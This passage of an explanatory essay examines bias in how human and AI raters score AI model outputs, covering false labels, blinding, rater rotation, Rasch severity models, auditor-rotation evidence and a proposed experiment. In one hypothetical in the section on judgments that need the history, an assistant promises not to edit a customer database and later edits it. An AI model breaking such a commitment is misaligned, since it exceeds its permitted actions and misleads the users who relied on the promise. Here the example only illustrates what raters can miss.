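*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found far larger effects from false names. Three older models each wrote a short blog post on each of ten topics and then judged all 30 posts. Claude chose its own post as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels, and 18.5% when its post was labeled "Gemini". Across the experiment, labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but scores for individual qualities by no more than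 12. With only ten topics, the exact figures could easily differ in a repeat.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Ansari and colleagues measured how much more highly each judge ranked its own answer than the other judges did. If the name "Claude" led all eight judges to move an answer up by one position, that measure wouldn't change. The medical experiment could therefore have missed the kind of shared reputation effect that the false labels revealed. A true name may also have little effect on a judge that already reacts to the style, whereas a false name conflicts with that style.

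Human raters and AI judges are not interchangeable in this research. Both gave more credit to texts labeled "human" in *Label Effects*, but in *The human-authorship halo* the 13 AI judges reacted more strongly than the people did. A human rater also isn't judging her own answers, as an AI judge might be. Still, someone who uses one assistant every day may come to like its style and favor it in a blind comparison, even without recognizing it. Hiding the model's name would not prevent this, and it is debatable whether the preference is a bias, since she may have good reasons for liking the style.

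### Judgments that need the history

Suppose an assistant promises in its second turn not to edit a customer database, then edits it in its ninth. A rater who sees only the ninth turn sees a tidy edit and gives it a 4. That rating is fair to the edit itself but misses the most important fact, which is that the assistant broke its promise. Without the history, she would also miss that the user had already corrected a small fault twice, or that the model had contradicted a plan it recommended two days earlier. Developers often want to know how the parts of a task fit together, especially when the task is long.

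Chan met similar problems in her own teaching. Anonymous marking made her feedback more consistent, but she couldn't refer to a student's earlier work or follow up on her own advice. It also became harder to notice when a student had handed in somebody else's essay, because the clue is often that the essay is unlike the student's usual work. Testers who know a model well can notice when a new version behaves out of character, as some did with GPT-4o, but blinding would prevent them from doing so. Some of the teachers in the study by Gurung and colleagues opposed always grading anonymously because they thought knowing the pupil helped them give better feedback.

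Blind rating also takes more time. The philosophy teacher found papers quicker to mark when they had names on them, because she already had an idea of each student and could skip passages. Blinding will therefore cost more for a developer who pays raters by the hour, but a rater who skips passages because she trusts the model is reporting what she expected instead of rating what the model wrote.

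When a rater judges part of a conversation, the developer can sometimes replace the earlier turns with a summary of what the user asked for and any promises that still apply, so the rater doesn't see how well the model answered before. But if the person who writes the summary has seen the model fail, the summary may give the rater the same bad impression.

### Scoring first and revealing the history afterwards

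A developer who needs both a fair score and a judgment of the model's record can ask for the score first. The rater sees the output and the task requirements without the model's name or history. She scores the output and notes any faults, and the software locks the score. She then sees what the model did earlier and answers separate questions about it.

A rater might give a coding assistant's Tuesday repair a 4 and note that it doesn't check for empty input. She then sees from the history that the user had complained about the same omission twice on Monday. The 4 doesn't change, and it goes into the average for quality or into the data for a reward model. The repeated fault goes into a separate record, which the developer can consult before a release. If the developer wants a single figure, she can decide in advance to subtract, say, half a point for each repeated fault and apply the rule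 to every model, so that the penalty doesn't depend on how annoyed the rater is.

Sometimes the model's history will lead a rater to a fault she missed, such as an invented function name of a kind the model has produced before. She should be able to report the fault as a correction for a second, blinded rater to check, but her own score should stay fixed so that the history can't bias it.

Repeating the procedure can weaken the blinding, because a rater who has seen a model's history may recognize its style in the next blind rating and score it according to what she expects. The developer could withhold the histories until she has scored a whole batch, or have someone else answer the questions about history. Nobody seems to have tested either version with people who rate AI models.

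The second judgment is also unprotected against bias, since a rater who has just read about three failures may well exaggerate the fourth. The trainee teachers counted errors fairly, which suggests that the questions should be about things another person can verify in the record. For example, "Did the model repeat a fault that the user had pointed out?" is a safer question than "How reliable is this model?"

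## Rotating raters, and how to measure the effect

A rater who has read hundreds of answers from one model may recognize its style even without its name. *Rotation* means replacing or reassigning raters so that none of them follows one model for that long. A rater who joins in the third month never saw the model's bad first week, so memory of it can't bias her ratings, though she may have heard about it. Rotation doesn't remove the effects of a model's reputation or of anything a vendor tells every new rater in a briefing.

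### What rotation averages out

Suppose each rater forms her own impression of a model, which shifts all her scores for it up or down, and these shifts have variance τ². (Here τ is the typical size of a personal shift, not of a shared one as in the earlier formula.) If one rater scores everything the model writes, the average contains her whole shift, however many outputs she reads. If R raters divide the outputs equally and form their impressions independently, the error variance of the average falls to τ²/R. With τ at 0.5 points, the typical error is 0.5 for one rater, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for 25, with no extra ratings to pay for.

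Averaging across raters doesn't reduce the effect of an impression they all share. If a vendor gives all 25 raters the same five practice answers, and those happen to be bad, everyone starts with the same bad impression. To keep impressions independent, it would be better to give each rater different practice answers and to ask raters not to discuss the model until their scores are in.

Rotation has a drawback if first impressions fade with experience. In the earlier example of raters who update by Bayes' rule, the gap in ratings between a good start and a bad one fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after 20 outputs. If a developer replaces raters after every five outputs, no one rates long enough for the gap to shrink that much. This does little harm if new raters' impressions vary at random, but if they have all heard the same rumor, longer stints would do more to correct their impressions.

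### When a change of rater looks like a change in the model

Rotation also loses expertise. If a newcomer finds fewer of a model's faults than the experienced rater she replaces, the reported fault rate will drop on the day she takes over, and the model will seem to have improved.

Differences in raters' severity can mislead in the same way. Say Anna gives one checkpoint's outputs an average of 4.2, then Ben replaces her and gives the next checkpoint's outputs an average of 3.8. Either the model got worse or Ben is stricter, and we can't tell which from these ratings alone.

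The same thing happens with automated judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing one version of an AI judge with another changed essay scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, enough to look like a serious decline in the students' writing. The usual agreement checks are a poor guide to how severe a judge is. The judges' scores all correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

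Overlapping assignments help solve the problem. Suppose Anna and Ben both score 30 of the same outputs, and Ben's average is 0.5 lower. Adding 0.5 to his 3.8 gives 4.3, which suggests that the new checkpoint is slightly better than the old one. But if the difference between their scores typically varies by a point from one output to the next, an estimate of the difference in severity from 30 outputs could be off by about 0.36 points either way, which is too imprecise to confirm an improvement of 0.1. With the AI judges, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes between versions, but detecting the smallest change required about 100.

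### Estimating severity and quality together

With dozens of raters, comparing them in pairs becomes impractical. Researchers in educational testing use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of every output and the severity of every rater from all the ratings at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. In slightly different notation, the formula is

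log(chance of score c + 1 / chance of score c) = θ − ρ − δ − κ_c

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion in question, and κ_c is how hard it is to get from score c to the next one. If the terms other than severity add up to 0.5, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is 1.65 times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. For a harsh rater with ρ = 1, the ratio is 0.61, so she is more likely to give the 4. A computer finds the values of all these terms that best fit the actual ratings.

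The method needs raters to share outputs, but not every pair has to. If Anna shares some outputs with Ben, and Ben shares others with Chloe, the model can compare Anna with Chloe. If two groups of raters have no outputs in common, the model can't distinguish a harsher group from one that had worse outputs to rate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give three to five raters per output as an example of a suitable design, and stress that these raters must also overlap across outputs.

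Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on human ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. They conclude that some systems looked good only because they had lenient raters.

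There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. The researchers also fit the model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a joint version from these data, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems right.

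Their estimates of a rater's severity also varied from one system to another. Some of this is probably noise from small samples, but expectation bias would produce the same pattern. The standard formula can't correct that bias because it gives each rater a single severity. For example, a rater might score model A's answers 0.4 points lower than her colleagues do but agree with them on model B's. If she rates equal numbers of both, her average severity is about 0.2 points. Adding 0.2 to all her scores leaves A too low by 0.2 and B too high by 0.2, so the unfair gap between the models is still 0.4.

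A version of the formula with a separate severity for each combination of rater and AI model could detect her grudge, as long as other people had scored the same answers. In a related analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch models to examine how nine AI models rated hate speech. The AI raters differed from human raters in severity and in how they responded to the identity of the group under attack. But finding that a rater is harsher on one AI model doesn't explain why. She might know its faults better than her colleagues do. And if all the raters dislike an AI model equally, none of them will look unusual, and their shared dislike will lower the formula's estimate of the model's quality.

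Psychiatric drug trials often reduce differences in rater severity by using fewer raters. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* gives the example of a trial at 30 sites that would need 60 to 75 local raters but only eight to ten central ones, who interview patients by video. A small group is easier to train and calibrate, and its members have less contact with the patients than local staff do. According to *The importance of rigor in postbaseline assessments in CNS clinical trials*, central raters in one anxiety trial recorded less improvement among patients on a placebo than local raters did. This could be because the local raters expected their patients to get better, but the two groups may also have differed in training.

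But with fewer raters, each personal impression has more influence. If τ is 0.5, the typical error from impressions is 0.18 with eight raters and 0.06 with 60. A developer with eight well-trained raters would therefore do best to have each rater score some outputs from every model.

### What auditors and inspectors have found

Governments have required companies to rotate their auditors for decades, and researchers still disagree about whether it works. The United States introduced a seven-year limit for the partner in charge of an audit in 1978 and cut it to five years after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm, generally at least every ten years. Supporters argue that a new auditor will question things the old one had stopped noticing. Opponents reply that the company loses an auditor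 who knows it well, and that the new one may miss errors while learning the business.

Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, counted 43 studies with results in favor of rotation, 41 against, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. The count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and many of them tested mandatory rotation only indirectly. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with changing the audit firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Researchers there often compared companies by how long they had kept their auditor, but a company that keeps the same auditor for 20 years may differ from others in many ways.

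Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) used records of the corrections that auditors required in companies' accounts, covering 6,341 company-years according to CUHK Business School. Corrections were more common both in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The new partner's fresh perspective can't explain the increase in the departing partner's last year. One of the researchers suggests that departing partners cleaned up the accounts before a successor could see them. If so, a developer might get part of the benefit without replacing anyone, by telling raters that a colleague will re-score a random sample of the outputs they rated.

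American data point the other way. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014 (2,385 of them, according to CPA Practice Advisor). They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look helps. Audit hours rose after a change. Some firms prepared by having the next partner shadow the current one, which preserves knowledge but could also pass on the current partner's opinion of the client.

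Changing the audit firm may do more than changing the audit partner. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) found evidence in favor of firm rotation in Europe, and suggested that gradual handovers within a firm might limit what a new partner can change. Raters at the same vendor share briefings and discussion channels, so moving a model to a different vendor might remove shared impressions that remain when only the rater changes.

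Inspections are closer to ratings than audits are. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in inspectors' standards. They think inspectors pay closer attention the first time. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (INFORMS, 2017) describes an analysis of 4,767 inspections of American factories. The researchers estimate that rotating the inspectors would prevent about 100 product recalls a year, or 20%, but this is a projection, not a trial result.

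All this research concerns people who become too comfortable with what they inspect. A grudge after a bad start is a different problem, and none of these results show how long one lasts. Auditors also work for the companies they check and may soften their judgment to keep the business, whereas a rater loses nothing by giving a model a low score. Rotating raters probably loses less knowledge than rotating auditors, because someone can learn a model's habits faster than a large company's accounts.

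The evidence on attention applies better to raters, who could easily start to skim by their five-hundredth answer from one model. Restaurants also adjusted to the preferences of the inspector they expected. A model trained on the judgments of a few long-serving raters could similarly learn their particular tastes, which is a reason to rotate raters even if none of them holds a grudge.

### One task at a time

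A developer can also change the order in which each rater works. *Evaluating students* (Bertram, 2012) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did this when grading exams early in his career. At first, he read all of one student's essays before moving on to the next student, and he noticed that each student's marks were suspiciously similar. If the first essay was good, he gave the student the benefit of the doubt whenever the second was vague. The first essay therefore counted for more, although he had told the class that both had equal weight.

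He switched to marking everyone's answer to one question before starting the next. A student's marks now often differed from question to question, which made him less confident in his judgment. He still thought the new method was better, because it "decorrelates error".

Suppose a rater scores one model on 20 tasks in a row, and her first impression adds 0.4 points to every score. Her average for the model is then 0.4 too high. If she instead scores every model's answer to the first task, then every answer to the second, and so on, with no names and in a new random order each time, a good first answer can't so easily raise the same model's later scores. Each score may still be 0.4 too high or too low for other reasons, such as the quality of the answer she happened to read just before. But these errors would differ from task to task, so her average over 20 tasks would typically be off by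 only about 0.09.

Working this way also makes comparisons between models fairer, because a harsh rater or a difficult task affects all the models and gives none of them an advantage.

Bertram suspects that each answer still influences the mark for the next student's answer to the same question, and one of his readers points out that this could raise or lower the mark. Another reader reshuffles the pile for every question, because students at the bottom tend to get shorter comments from a tired grader. Reshuffling AI models' answers would spread both problems evenly across the models.

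A third objection to Kahneman's method is harder to avoid. Students often explain something fully in their first answer and only briefly in the second, because they expect the grader to read both. Later turns of a conversation with an AI model depend on earlier ones in the same way. The method therefore suits separate tasks, but a rater judging a long conversation has to read it in order.

### The missing experiment

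No published experiment seems to have varied whether raters first saw good or bad outputs from an AI model, then had them all rate the same long series of outputs. The closest precedent, a study of Chinese teachers by Loyalka and colleagues, included only two essays after the one that varied and did not test blinding or rotation.

A researcher could first collect a few hundred outputs from one model and have a separate panel score them without seeing the model's name. The ten best would serve as the good start and the ten worst as the bad start, with 90 ordinary outputs following either one. Because all the outputs come from the same model, the researcher wouldn't have to lie about who wrote them.

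Every rater would first score ten outputs from unrelated models, to measure her severity before she forms any impression of the model being studied. The Chinese teachers marked a practice essay for the same reason. A computer would then randomly assign each rater to the good start, the bad start or no early history. The raters with no early history would score ten more outputs from unrelated models, so that everyone had the same amount of practice.

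All three groups would then score the same 90 outputs. The order would vary between raters, but each group would use the same set of orders. At five minutes per output, the whole job would take about nine hours, so it would have to run over several days. This would also test whether an impression lasts overnight.

The main result is the gap in scores between the good-start and bad-start groups over outputs 1 to 10, 41 to 50 and 81 to 90. The researcher should also ask raters what they expect, because equal scores would prove very little if both groups had the same expectations. Being asked might make raters more careful, so only a random half should get the question. Loyalka and colleagues also timed how long teachers spent on each essay, and timing raters would show whether those with low expectations read less carefully. Asking for an overall verdict at the end would test whether a bad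 start affects general opinions more than individual scores, as the evidence from report cards and robots suggests.

To test blinding, half of each group would see the label "Assistant K" on the model's early and later outputs, while the other half would see no labels and be told only that the outputs came from several assistants. A gap could appear even without labels, because an ordinary answer may look good after ten terrible ones, whoever wrote it, and because some raters may recognize the model's style. Subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with labels would show how much the label adds to the gap.

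Rotation needs a different test, because a newcomer who knows nothing about the model can't be influenced by her predecessor's bad start. It would be more useful to have some raters hand over after 45 outputs and write their successor a short note, while other newcomers get no note. If successors who read notes from raters with a bad start give lower scores than those who read notes from raters with a good start, the notes have passed on the impression. To measure how much expertise rotation loses, the researcher could plant the same fault in several of the remaining outputs and count how many of these faults newcomers and long-serving raters each find.

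### How many raters it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

raters. The table applies this to the average effect of 0.36 among graders and to a smaller effect of 0.2. Testing whether blinding works takes more people, because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own error.

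| Aim | Raters in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 0.36 between a good and a bad start | 121 |
| Detect a gap of 0.2 | 392 |
| Show that hiding the name removes a gap of 0.36 | 242 |
| Show that hiding the name halves a gap of 0.36 | 969 |

The last two aims each require four groups (a good or bad start, with or without labels), so they would take about 970 and 3,900 raters in total, respectively. The group with no history could also need to be large. If its scores fall halfway between those of the other two groups, it differs from each by only 0.18, and detecting that takes about 485 raters per group.

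Using the scores from before the early history can reduce the number of raters needed. Loyalka and colleagues assumed that what they knew about each teacher beforehand, including the mark for the practice essay, would explain 40% of the variation in marks. On the same assumption, the number falls from 121 to 73, or from 392 to 235. Averaging each rater's scores over ten outputs would reduce it further by removing some random variation.

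### How to read the results

The gap here is the good-start group's average minus the bad-start group's, in standard deviations. The values of 0.36 are only an example.

| Outputs 1 to 10 | Outputs 81 to 90 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | About 0 | No bias |
| 0.36 | Close to 0 | Fading bias |
| 0.36 | Clearly above 0 and no longer shrinking | Lock-in |
| Below 0 | Any value | Contrast: the bad start raised later scores |

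A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there is no bias. With 121 raters in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, the margin of error is about 0.25 either way. If the final measured gap is 0.10, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.35, so the bias may have disappeared or hardly changed. With 392 raters in each group, the margin is 0.14, so a measured gap near zero would rule out an effect of 0.2. The researcher should decide in advance how small a gap is too small to matter, and report that there is no bias only if the whole range lies within that limit.

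Lock-in is the hardest result to establish. If a curve fitted to the gap doesn't clearly level off above zero, the same raters could come back a month later and score another 90 outputs.

With three groups of 121, the basic experiment would take about 3,300 hours of paid work. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators for its public dataset, so a large developer could afford an experiment of this size.
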